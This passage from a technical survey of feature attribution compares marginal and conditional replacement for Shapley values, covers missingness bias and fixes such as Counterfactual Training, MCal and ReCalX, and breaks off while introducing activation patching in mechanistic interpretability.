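Frye and colleagues made 10,000 rows with 20 features each. Every row has a hidden value z, either 0 or 1. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features are noisy readings of z. The other 1% are outliers, in which the first five features are readings of the opposite value. The correct explanation of an outlier is therefore that x₁ to x₅ disagree with the rest. An isolation forest, a model that detects unusual rows, identified the outliers with 100% accuracy. They counted an explanation as correct only if x₁ to x₅ had the five highest scores.

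They repeated the experiment with noise levels ranging from a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.15. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest level, and about two thirds at the highest. The conditional error rate was far lower throughout. In one outlier they plot, marginal replacement scored x₇, an ordinary feature, above x₂, x₄ and x₅.

For example, suppose an outlier has z = 0 and only x₆ to x₁₀ are known. All five are close to 0, which is normal for z = 0. Marginal replacement fills in the other 15 features from another row, and z is 1 in about half of all rows. When it is, the result has five features near 0 and fifteen near 1, the kind of disagreement that makes a row an outlier. The forest flags the row, and the attribution method credits the five ordinary features that were known. Conditional replacement would draw values near 0 for the other features, and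 the forest would not flag the row.

This is the strongest experiment in favour of conditional replacement, because the right answer comes from how the data were made and not from either method's definition of importance. But the setup favoured conditional replacement. The features are very strongly correlated, and explaining why a row is an outlier depends on those correlations. Frye and colleagues could also draw replacements from the exact conditional distribution because they had specified it themselves, whereas nobody knows that distribution for real data.

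A second set of experiments concerns scores averaged over a whole data set. If each score measures a feature's contribution to the probability of the correct label, the average can be read as that feature's share of the model's accuracy. Marginal averages can come out negative, which would mean that the model does better without the feature. Frye and colleagues give a small example that can be read as disease severity, intensity of treatment and death. Severe cases get more treatment, so treatment is correlated with death, although at any given severity it slightly lowers the risk. Knowing the treatment helps to predict who dies, and its conditional average is positive. Its marginal average is negative, because marginal replacement gives too much weight to rare combinations, such as a mild case with intensive treatment that ends in death. One measurement also got a large negative marginal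 average in a network that predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, from closely correlated weights and lengths.

### The value function of an accurate model

Conditional replacement also gives v(S) a simple meaning when the model is good. Write f_y(x) for the probability that the model assigns to label y. Conditional replacement averages it over the possible values of the masked features:

v(S) = Σ f_y(x_S, x_R) p(x_R | x_S)

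Now suppose the model is as good as it can be, so that f_y(x) equals the true probability p(y | x). Then:

1. Substituting gives v(S) = Σ p(y | x_S, x_R) p(x_R | x_S).
2. By the product rule, each term is the joint probability p(y, x_R | x_S).
3. Summing over every possible x_R leaves v(S) = p(y | x_S).

So v(S) is the correct probability of the label given only the features in S, and a feature's Shapley value is how much learning that feature changes this probability on average. The derivation fails at the second step for marginal replacement, because multiplying by p(x_R) instead of p(x_R | x_S) doesn't give the joint probability unless the known and masked features are independent.

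Covert and colleagues similarly argue that, once a model comes with a data distribution, conditional replacement is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Marginal replacement is inconsistent with them in the toy data, where f outputs 4 for everyone with a = 1. The average output given a = 1 is therefore 4, but marginal replacement puts it at 3. Covert and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, explanations based on conditional replacement measure the information that each feature conveys.

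Frye and colleagues checked the limit on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. With only ten binary features, almost any set of known answers had matching rows in the real data, so they didn't need to model the data. They also retrained the model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and calculated the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature. These gains agreed with the original forest's conditional scores but not with its marginal scores.

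An analyst can therefore learn from one model what would otherwise require training 1,024, if that model is accurate. If it is inaccurate, v(S) is still the average of its outputs, including its errors, so it may not match what retrained models would predict.

### Estimating what the masked features would be

Few tables have enough matching rows for the exact calculation that was possible with the drug survey, so researchers mostly fit a second model to the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares the main ways of doing this, and *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a package for R and Python that implements most of them. According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all other software for Shapley values computes only the marginal kind, which is easier to calculate.

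The simplest method assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The analyst needs only the averages μ and covariances Σ of the columns, because the conditional distribution is then also Gaussian, with mean

μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

Two features might each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If the first is known to be 2, the method draws the second from a distribution with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.44. Marginal replacement would draw it from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the value would rarely be close to 1.8.

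Real columns are often lopsided or bounded, and a Gaussian copula allows for this:

1. Convert each column to a Gaussian shape by replacing each value with the Gaussian value of the same rank.
2. Draw the masked features as in the Gaussian method.
3. Convert the draws back to the original scales.

This keeps each column's actual distribution and assumes only that the dependence between columns is Gaussian. Neither method handles categories such as occupation unless the analyst first converts them to numbers.

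Generative models make weaker assumptions. One kind grows a decision tree for each coalition to group the training rows by their values on the known features, then draws replacements from the group that contains x. Another is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a few hidden variables and reconstruct it. If it is trained to reconstruct randomly masked features, one network can be used for every coalition. Frye and colleagues proposed a version of this.

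Their other proposal does not require modeling the data distribution. v(S) is the mean of the model's output given x_S, and the mean is the constant that predicts the output with the smallest average squared error. An analyst can therefore estimate v(S) with a regression that predicts the model's output from the features in S alone. The regression is trained on real rows and the model's outputs for them, so this method never runs the model on an artificial input.

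The analyst can fit a separate regression for each coalition except the empty and full ones, whose values are easy to get. This takes 2ⁿ − 2 regressions for n features. Alternatively, a single regression can cover all these coalitions, with extra columns to mark which features are masked. If every training row is repeated once per coalition, 1,000 rows become 254,000 for 8 features and about 65.5 million for 16. Frye and colleagues avoid building this table by sampling coalitions at random as they train a neural network.

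The newest approach uses tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained to make predictions from tables they have never seen. TabPFN, one such model, was trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. It takes a table of examples and some new rows, and predicts the missing column without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN as the regression for each coalition, which greatly reduces the computation needed for thousands of separate regressions. *ExplainerPFN* introduces a foundation model that estimates Shapley-style scores without access to the model it explains.

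### Accuracy and cost

To measure accuracy directly, Olsen and colleagues simulated eight Gaussian features, for which they could calculate the true conditional scores. When the features were correlated, methods that assumed a Gaussian distribution usually came closest, as expected. Marginal replacement did well when the features were independent but was often the worst method when they were strongly correlated. When the data followed a different, skewed distribution, the Gaussian method got worse, and the autoencoder generally ranked second, behind a method that assumed the correct distribution.

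For real data the true scores are unknown, so researchers use a criterion from Frye and colleagues: the average squared difference between the model's full output f(x) and the estimated v(S). The exact conditional v has the lowest possible error. That minimum is above zero, because a few features rarely determine the output, and it is usually unknown. Researchers can therefore use the criterion to rank methods, but usually not to measure how close any of them is to the minimum. The minimum is known for the drug survey, where the exact conditional average has an error of 0.0436. Direct regression reached 0.0441, the autoencoder 0.0536 and marginal replacement 0.0634. Direct regression also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the autoencoder, but it has to be trained again for each new model, whereas one autoencoder can serve every model trained on the same data.

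The following table compares errors and running times from Olsen and Christensen, who used the same data sets and predictive models as the 2023 comparison. The TabPFN column gives results for the most accurate variant that uses a separate regression for each coalition.

| Data set | Features | Marginal replacement | Best earlier method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 (autoencoder, 12 hours) | 1.142 (4 minutes) |
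| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 (linear regression, 2 seconds) | 0.125 (12 minutes) |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 (random forest, 9 hours) | 0.129 (29 minutes) |
| Census income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 (boosted trees, 35 days) | 0.029 (3 days) |

The times are only roughly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods ran on ordinary processors. The improvement for abalone and the census is still large in practice. A variant of TabPFN that needs less computation got the same census error, to three decimals, in about 11 hours.

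On the wine data, TabPFN looks more than marginally worse than the best method, although Olsen and Christensen describe it as only marginally worse where it doesn't win. The random-forest regression reduced the error of marginal replacement by 0.074, while TabPFN reduced it by 0.016 and the variants trained only on synthetic data reduced it by at most 0.003. This is probably because the wine model is itself a random forest, whose output moves in jumps, and TabPFN is better at smooth functions. Olsen and colleagues had already advised using a regression of the same form as the model. An analyst with only black-box access may not know the model's form, but she can try several regressions and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out rows.

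Computation time matters as much as accuracy for anyone who has to explain many predictions. The methods that draw replacements can need almost 16 million model runs to explain 250 predictions with eight features. The Gaussian method took 37 minutes for one such set, while a regression method took under two minutes to train and then half a second to explain all 250. Jullum and colleagues instead reduce computation by choosing and weighting coalitions more carefully, and report that this matches the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

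None of the tables above has more than 14 features, but Frye and colleagues also applied both of their methods to images of handwritten digits, where direct regression cut the error from 0.0448 to 0.0121. The resulting scores trace the pen strokes, while the marginal scores are faint and scattered. This is encouraging, but tidier scores aren't necessarily more accurate, and the lower error shows only that direct regression estimates the conditional average better.

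### When the estimate is wrong

A bad estimate of the conditional distribution can be worse than marginal replacement, which ignores the correlations between features. On the wine data, Olsen and colleagues tried a method that assumes a Burr distribution, which is skewed and strictly positive. Its error was 0.202, compared with 0.145 for marginal replacement. Their version of Frye and colleagues' neural regression also did worse than marginal replacement, with errors of 0.170 on the wine data and 0.085 on the census data, where marginal replacement had an error of 0.041. Frye and colleagues had found the opposite with their own census model, so the method's performance evidently depends a great deal on the details of the model and the training.

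Keeping masked inputs close to natural data is harder with a small data set. When Olsen and colleagues cut the training data from 1,000 rows to 100, marginal replacement became more competitive because there was less data from which to learn the correlations between features.

Yeh and colleagues point out that if every row is unique and a direct regression is flexible enough to memorise the training data, its best fit to those data is the same as exact matching. All the features then get equal scores, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example. Limiting the regression's flexibility can prevent this. The good results on held-out rows suggest that the problem isn't inevitable, but an analyst who checks only the training error could miss it.

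Widely used software has had estimation problems too. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, trained a decision tree on 10,000 rows with three Gaussian features, so that they could calculate the conditional averages exactly. The estimates from the SHAP package's tree algorithm were far from the exact values, and so were the resulting Shapley values. An alternative that counts how many training rows satisfy the conditions of each leaf came much closer. In the drug survey, Frye and colleagues also found that the TreeSHAP scores roughly followed the marginal ones. They explain that trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and TreeSHAP favours features that appear in early splits.

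Marginal replacement also has sampling error, but more samples reduce it. With conditional replacement, if the estimated distribution is wrong, more samples make the scores more precise without correcting that error. Readers also can't tell from the scores how much of each one comes from the model that generates the replacements.

### Credit for features the model ignores

Critics most often complain that conditional replacement gives credit to features the model doesn't use, and better estimates of the conditional distribution don't fix this. In Janzing and colleagues' example f = x₁, the unused x₂ gets half the credit even when the conditional distribution is known exactly.

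Frye and colleagues reply that a conditional score measures how much the model depends on the information in a feature, not on the feature's place in the formula. Since x₂ is a copy of x₁, someone who learns x₂ can predict the output perfectly, and x₂'s score reflects that. On this view, the formula is a poor guide because many different formulas give the same outputs on every natural input. Enouen and Liu (2025) agree, writing in *InstaSHAP* that baseline and marginal methods "significantly overemphasize the algebraic structure of the model".

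The reply is convincing for someone who wants to know what the predictions reveal or which groups they favour. If a lender deletes the gender column but its model can infer gender from the other columns, a score of zero for gender doesn't rule out predictions that favour one gender. The reply is less convincing for the moving company, where gender would get a nonzero conditional score even if the model used only lifting ability. The auditor needs to know whether the model uses gender or lifting ability, and the conditional score alone can't show which.

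Conditional scores also can't distinguish features that repeat the same information from features that are informative only in combination, as Enouen and Liu prove. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the two are always identical and the model outputs x₁, each feature scores 1/4 at the input (1, 1). If they are instead independent and the model outputs 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise, each feature again scores 1/4 at that input.

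| Model and data | Nothing known | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁, identical columns | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Output 1 if equal, independent columns | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |

The scores are the same in both cases, even though either feature is enough to determine the output in the first and neither helps without the other in the second. This happens because the Shapley value divides shared credit equally. Marginal replacement doesn't fix the problem, because the two methods agree when features are independent, so the second row would be the same with either method.

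Enouen and Liu suggest training a generalised additive model on the same data as the original model. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature and has no terms that combine features. If it is as accurate as the original model, the analyst can generally trust the Shapley values. Enouen and Liu found that these models often did well on tabular data but did far worse than an ordinary neural network at identifying birds in photographs.

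## The case for preparing the model for missing inputs

Marginal and conditional replacement both leave the model unchanged and differ only in what they substitute for a masked feature. A third group of researchers would rather change the model. An ordinary image network treats a black patch as part of the picture because it was never trained to interpret one as "unknown". If a network is trained to interpret masked features as missing, or its design lets an analyst leave features out, even a crude masking method may be good enough.

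### Photographs that turn into crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the masking itself rather than by the loss of information. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs, dividing each photograph into 196 square patches and blacking out more and more of the patches.

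ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were blacked out. A grid of black squares does look a bit like a crossword, but that label describes the mask and not the worm. Across the whole data set, the network's predictions for intact photographs were spread roughly evenly over the classes, but with half the patches black they were concentrated in a few, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

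Lost information doesn't explain this well. The predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues started by removing the least eye-catching patches, which are mostly background. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Someone who sees three quarters of a dog might name the wrong breed, but wouldn't call it a carton. Filling the patches with an average colour, a random colour or random noise gave similar results. Blurring them caused less bias, but left some of their information visible.

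The bias also affects attribution scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on 10,000 photographs with eight different fill colours, then compared the top-scoring patches for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, these patches overlapped barely more than random sets of patches, so the explanation of a prediction depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of fill colour.

They also blacked out the top-scoring patches to see how soon the prediction changed. ResNet-50's own LIME scores did no better than random scores or scores computed for a different network. But this test uses black patches too, so we can't tell whether the scores or the test was at fault.

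### Leaving patches out

A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so every position needs a value. A vision transformer instead converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. An analyst can therefore delete the tokens of the masked patches and pass on the rest with their original positions. This method, called token dropping, needs no replacement value.

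Jain and colleagues tried it on a vision transformer about the size of ResNet-50. The transformer labelled the masked flatworm "flatworm" or "sea slug", and its predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes as they removed patches. When its prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. In a separate experiment they removed the people from 21,634 photographs, and the transformer's list of the other objects changed less than ResNet-50's did. LIME scores computed for the transformer were also clearly better at finding the patches that mattered to it than random scores or scores from other networks.

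The transformer's LIME scores agreed perfectly across the eight colours, but only because token dropping doesn't use a colour. Token dropping removes one arbitrary choice, but the agreement doesn't show that the scores are right. Some of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out its patches instead of dropping them, it was still much less biased than ResNet-50, although dropping them worked better.

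Convolutional networks can improve too. After Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with half the patches blacked out, the network changed its predictions much less often, and its LIME scores became better than random. The same training made little difference to the transformer.

### Scores that depend on the random seed

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that, for a single trained model, the output clearly changed because the analyst replaced some features. They are therefore unconvinced by the usual objection to unnatural inputs, that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Defenders of marginal replacement could make the same argument.

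Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect how the model learned from data to treat a feature as evidence, but the training data doesn't determine the model's output on inputs unlike any it was trained on. That output depends instead on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies it gets from its design and training settings.

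Hase and colleagues give the example of BERT, a language model, trained further to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To mask a word, the analyst replaces it with BERT's mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. The word's score is its output minus the output for the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Suppose two training runs produce models with identical outputs for every word, including a 0.95 probability that "superb" is positive, but one model gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The score for "superb" is 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second.

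This is a good argument, but Hase and colleagues support it mainly with general facts about how sensitive neural networks are to their random seeds. Their experiments measure accuracy on masked text, not how much the scores vary from seed to seed. Hooker and Mentch's simulation is more direct evidence, since the predictions of their 100 networks differed from one another far more where there were no training data.

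### Five ways to hide a word

Before changing the training, Hase and colleagues compared five ways to mask text for ordinary models:

- Mask token: replace the word with the model's mask symbol.
- Attention mask: leave the word in place but stop the rest of the network from reading it.
- Slice out: delete the word and close the gap.
- Zero vector: replace the numbers that represent the word with zeros.
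- Marginalize: fill the gap with words that a language model finds plausible, and average the predictions over ten fill-ins.

They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Then they hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell. They treated a smaller drop as a sign that the masked text was closer to the model's training data.

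The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on the sentence pairs and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. The zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and marginalizing was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

That last result is surprising, because marginalizing is a form of conditional replacement and produces the most natural text of the five. For an accurate model, averaging over the exact conditional distribution gives the best possible prediction from the words that remain, so no other method should beat it. Unnatural inputs therefore probably don't explain the poor result.

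A better explanation is that the fill-ins change the meaning. Suppose the pair is "A man is sleeping on a bench" and "A man is asleep", and the word "asleep" is hidden. A language model might fill in "eating", and the classifier would correctly label the new pair a contradiction. That counts as an error, even though the new sentence is natural. The mask token adds no such false evidence. An exact average would give each fill-in the right weight, but the fill-ins came from a general-purpose language model that had not been fitted to these data sets. With 80% of the words hidden, it had to generate most of the text.

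The comparison was also unequal. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random masks per input and took a majority vote of the predictions. Marginalizing was too slow for that, so they used only one mask. When each mask hides 80% of the words, ten masks together reveal about 89% of them, while a single mask reveals 20%. Some of the 10 points must come from this difference, but nobody has measured how much. The ranking of the other four methods is more reliable, because they all used the majority vote and none adds new words.

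### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues propose to make masked inputs a normal part of training. Their method, Counterfactual Training, changes only how the training batches are put together:

1. Take a batch of labelled texts.
2. For each text, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words.
3. Choose which words to keep, also at random, and mask the rest.
4. Add the masked copy to the batch with the original label.
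5. Train on the doubled batch as usual.

A masked text can keep its original label even when the words that justify the label are gone. Many different texts look alike once most of their words are hidden, so the model does best by learning how often each label goes with the words that remain. This means it learns p(y | x_S), which conditional replacement also gives for an accurate model, but without requiring a separate model of the data.

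On the sentence pairs, the method raised BERT's accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between masking methods, though with 80% of the words hidden, accuracy was still 2.2 points lower with the zero vector than with the attention mask. Whether the model had trained on masked text mattered far more than how the words were masked. The comparison left out marginalizing, which took too much computation. Some of the gain is probably a new skill, because training on fragments makes a model better at guessing from them.

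Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets. The largest drop was 1.5 points, on a set of questions about medical trials, and accuracy on a fact-checking set did not fall.

A further experiment suggests that ordinary models can look easier to explain than they are. For each text, Hase and colleagues searched for a small set of words that would keep the model's confidence high when everything else was masked. On the sentence pairs, with the best sets found by search, ordinary BERT lost no confidence on average, while the counterfactually trained BERT lost 14 points. With the words LIME chose, ordinary BERT lost 20 points and the counterfactually trained BERT lost 27. Hase and colleagues think the search does better on ordinary BERT because it is easy to find strange inputs that push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1.

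They acknowledge that the solution is incomplete. The training masks are random, while an explanation method may choose very particular ones. Training on real explanations could multiply the computation by up to 1,000. They also can't guarantee that the seed no longer affects the scores.

### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Counterfactual Training can only be used by someone who can retrain the model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) corrects the model's outputs without changing the model itself. In one of the paper's examples, a vision transformer detects a tumour in a brain scan but changes its prediction to "healthy" when irrelevant parts are masked, even though the tumour is still visible.

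They measure missingness bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let pₖ be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class k, and qₖ the share of masked inputs. Then

missingness bias = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

The bias is zero if masking doesn't change the share of scans the model assigns to each class. If a model classifies 50% of complete scans and 80% of masked scans as healthy, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

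The correction, MCal, works on the model's logits, which are its raw scores for the classes before it converts them to probabilities:

1. Run the model f on many inputs x and on masked copies x′.
2. Replace the logits z of each masked copy with Wz + b, where W is a square table of numbers and b is a list with one number per class.
3. Choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for each masked copy comes as close as possible to the model's own prediction for the complete input.
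4. Repeat this for different masking rates, and later use the correction fitted at the nearest rate.

Step 3 minimizes the average cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers:

L(W, b) = E[ CrossEntropy( W f(x′) + b, Class(f(x)) ) ]

Here Class(f(x)) is the class that the model predicts for the complete input, so the method needs no true labels. If masking added 2 to the logit for "healthy", the fit could set b to subtract 2. With four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers, and the fit cannot get stuck in a false minimum of the loss. In a test with data sets of different sizes, every fit took five seconds or less.

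Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical data, using a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions, and boosted decision trees for tables. The table gives the missingness bias, averaged over masking rates. "Retrained" models were trained on inputs with about half the features masked. "Built-in" means the model skipped the masked features, much as in token dropping, or used its own method for handling missing values.

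| Data | Unmodified | Retrained | Built-in | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.004 |
| MedQA exam questions | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| MedMCQA exam questions | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.009 |
| PhysioNet table | 0.117 | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.213 | under 0.001 |
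| Fetal heart-rate table | 0.106 | 0.007 | 0.285 | 0.003 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every data set except the brain scans, where retraining did better. The built-in methods did surprisingly badly. Skipping patches barely helped with the medical images, although it had worked well on ImageNet. One possible reason is that a photograph of a dog contains many clues to its class, while the only sign of disease in a scan may be one small tumour. If the masking hides the tumour, the model can reasonably classify the scan as healthy.

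### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often "a superficial artifact" of a model's outputs rather than a flaw in its internal representations. If so, expensive retraining is often unnecessary.

The way MCal is fitted supports this, because the fit aims to match the corrected prediction for each masked input to the model's prediction for the same input unmasked. A measure based on class shares could look good even if the correction had relabelled the wrong scans. But if the masked logits carried no information, the best fit would assign every input to the most common class, and the measured bias would usually stay high. The low figures therefore suggest that the masked logits still contain much of the information needed to classify the scans.

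Other parts of the evidence are weaker, because the measure counts some sensible behaviour as bias. If 60% of scans are healthy, the best guess for a completely masked scan is always "healthy". This gives a missingness bias of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, which is more than any figure in the table. Accuracy on masked inputs is a better test, and Sridhar and colleagues found that it was comparable or higher after the correction. This is reassuring, but much less dramatic than the falls in bias in the table.

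The comparison with retraining also gives MCal an advantage, because MCal had a separate correction for each of 10 or 16 masking rates, while a single retrained model had to handle them all. When Sridhar and colleagues used a single correction for all the rates, it typically did worse than retraining. So changing the model's internals seems to achieve something that a single linear correction can't.

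They also report that LIME and SHAP explain the corrected brain-scan model better, because the model keeps more of its confidence when shown only the top-scoring patches. But MCal is trained to make the outputs for masked scans match those for complete scans, so confidence should rise whichever patches remain. A comparison with randomly chosen patches would show whether the rankings had improved.

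Finally, the main experiments don't include a convolutional network on ImageNet, where Jain and colleagues found a strong bias. With 1,000 classes, W would have a million entries and could easily overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a smaller version for such cases and accept that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model. Their results still show that a simple correction can remove most of the shift in class shares for several different models, which is useful even if "superficial" is too strong a word.

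### Whether it is still the same model

The main objection to preparing the model is that a retrained or corrected model is no longer the one the analyst set out to explain. Jain and colleagues themselves make this point about retraining.

The objection is serious. Suppose the moving company's model uses lifting ability and ignores gender, and an auditor retrains a copy of it on masked applications. When lifting ability is masked, the copy can predict better by inferring it from gender, so it learns to use gender. The auditor then wrongly concludes that the company's model uses gender, when only the copy does. In the earlier example of f = x₁ with two identical columns, retraining would give the unused x₂ half the credit, as conditional replacement does.

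One answer is to deploy the prepared model, so that the model being explained is the one in use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa on 16 data sets. They left half of each training batch intact and masked tokens in the other half at random rates from 0% to 100%. On unmasked texts, the models performed as well as ordinary ones, although they needed about twice as much training and a few runs were unstable.

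Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the preparation worked by masking every word. A model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary models did worse, so the masking was misleading them. The prepared models met this baseline. A statistical test of their internal activations also found little sign that partly masked texts were unusual for them.

Preparing the model is a good answer for a developer who plans ahead, but it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model, or explain decisions that an older model has already made. A prepared model may also use gender only when lifting ability is masked. The scores would then describe the right model, but in a situation that no real applicant is in.

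Token dropping avoids retraining, and Jain and colleagues found that their original transformer behaved much like a retrained one. But token dropping requires a suitable architecture and enough access to change how the model processes its input.

Output corrections such as MCal need only the logits, and the original model can still make every real prediction. The correction changes only the value function v(S), which an analyst has to construct anyway. MCal is close to Frye and colleagues' direct regression, except that it starts from the model's response to the masked input instead of the known features.

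This helps with features the model ignores. If the model never responds to x₂, masking x₂ doesn't change the logits, and a single correction for all masking rates gives x₂ a score of zero. Separate corrections for each rate lose this guarantee. Take f = x₁ again, with zeros as the replacement and ideal corrections:

| Known features at (1, 1) | Model's output | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 |
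| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ | 0 | 1/3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The model outputs 0 in the first and third rows, but the corrected values differ because the masking rates differ. An output of 0 is uninformative when everything is masked, but it is weak evidence that x₁ really is 0 when only one feature is masked. As a result, x₂ gets a score of −1/12 even though the model doesn't use it. The error is small here, but it comes from the same rate-specific corrections that gave MCal its best results.

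Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, propose a more limited correction because they worry that arbitrary changes to the outputs could distort the model's behaviour. Their method, ReCalX, divides all the logits by one positive number, chosen separately for each range of masking rates. This changes the model's confidence without changing the ranking of the classes.

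Decker and colleagues measured the mismatch between models' confidence and their accuracy on ImageNet photographs with blacked-out regions. At the worst masking level, ReCalX reduced the mismatch from 0.418 to 0.013 for ResNet-50 and from 0.262 to 0.008 for a vision transformer. The usual version of this correction, fitted only on complete photographs, slightly increased the transformer's mismatch.

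But a correction that preserves the order of the classes can't fix a wrong label. If ResNet-50 classifies a masked image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, ReCalX only lowers the confidence of that prediction. MCal can change the label to "flatworm", but then the prediction is no longer ResNet-50's.

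## The case for examining the model's internal computation

Masking inputs, however carefully it is done, produces a score for each feature. Some researchers think this is the wrong kind of explanation, because it shows which parts of an input mattered but not what the model computed from them. They would rather study the computation itself, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

### What an input score leaves out

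Suppose two small models each take two features that are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first model outputs the average of the features. The second, introduced earlier, outputs 1 when the features are equal and 0 when they differ. At the input (1, 1), both models output 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4 in both models, under both marginal and conditional replacement. At (0, 0), the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, but nobody could predict this difference from the scores at (1, 1).

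The analyst can compute scores for (0, 0) too, but only after running the model on that input, by which point she already knows the output. Still, masking could show whether the moving company's model used gender or lifting ability, which correlations in a test set couldn't. So some critics go too far when they conclude that attribution adds little to noticing which features go with which answers on a test set. But they are right that scores for familiar inputs are a weak basis for predicting what a model will do with unfamiliar ones.

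Kästner and Crook make a philosophical version of this argument in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They accept that LIME helps people compare classifiers, but they think no number of such explanations is enough to understand how the whole system works. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An attribution method could highlight the label, but that wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words, which makes the mistake easy to understand and suggests that other labels would cause similar mistakes.

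Kästner and Crook's main example of a mechanistic explanation is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect. They then traced the connections back from the curve-detecting neurons and found that small edge filters feed into detectors for rough lines, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into full curve detectors. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but it can be described in a few sentences.

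Olah and colleagues also checked that the neurons responded to curves in real photographs, and to artificial curves regardless of fill or colour. One of them then used the description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that the description is right, because a wrong one would be unlikely to produce a working copy. However, curve detection is a simple task and an early step in a much larger computation.

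### Copying an activation from one prompt to another

Researchers have to find where a computation happens before they can describe it. The standard method is activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run to another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it with two prompts about landmarks.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and process them in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input. A component's activation is its output on a particular prompt.

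Patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the third run produces "Paris", the component probably carries information that the model uses to identify the city. To measure smaller effects, the analyst subtracts the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris" in each run. With D for this difference,

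patching effect = (D in run 3 − D in run 2) / (D in run 1 − D in run 2)

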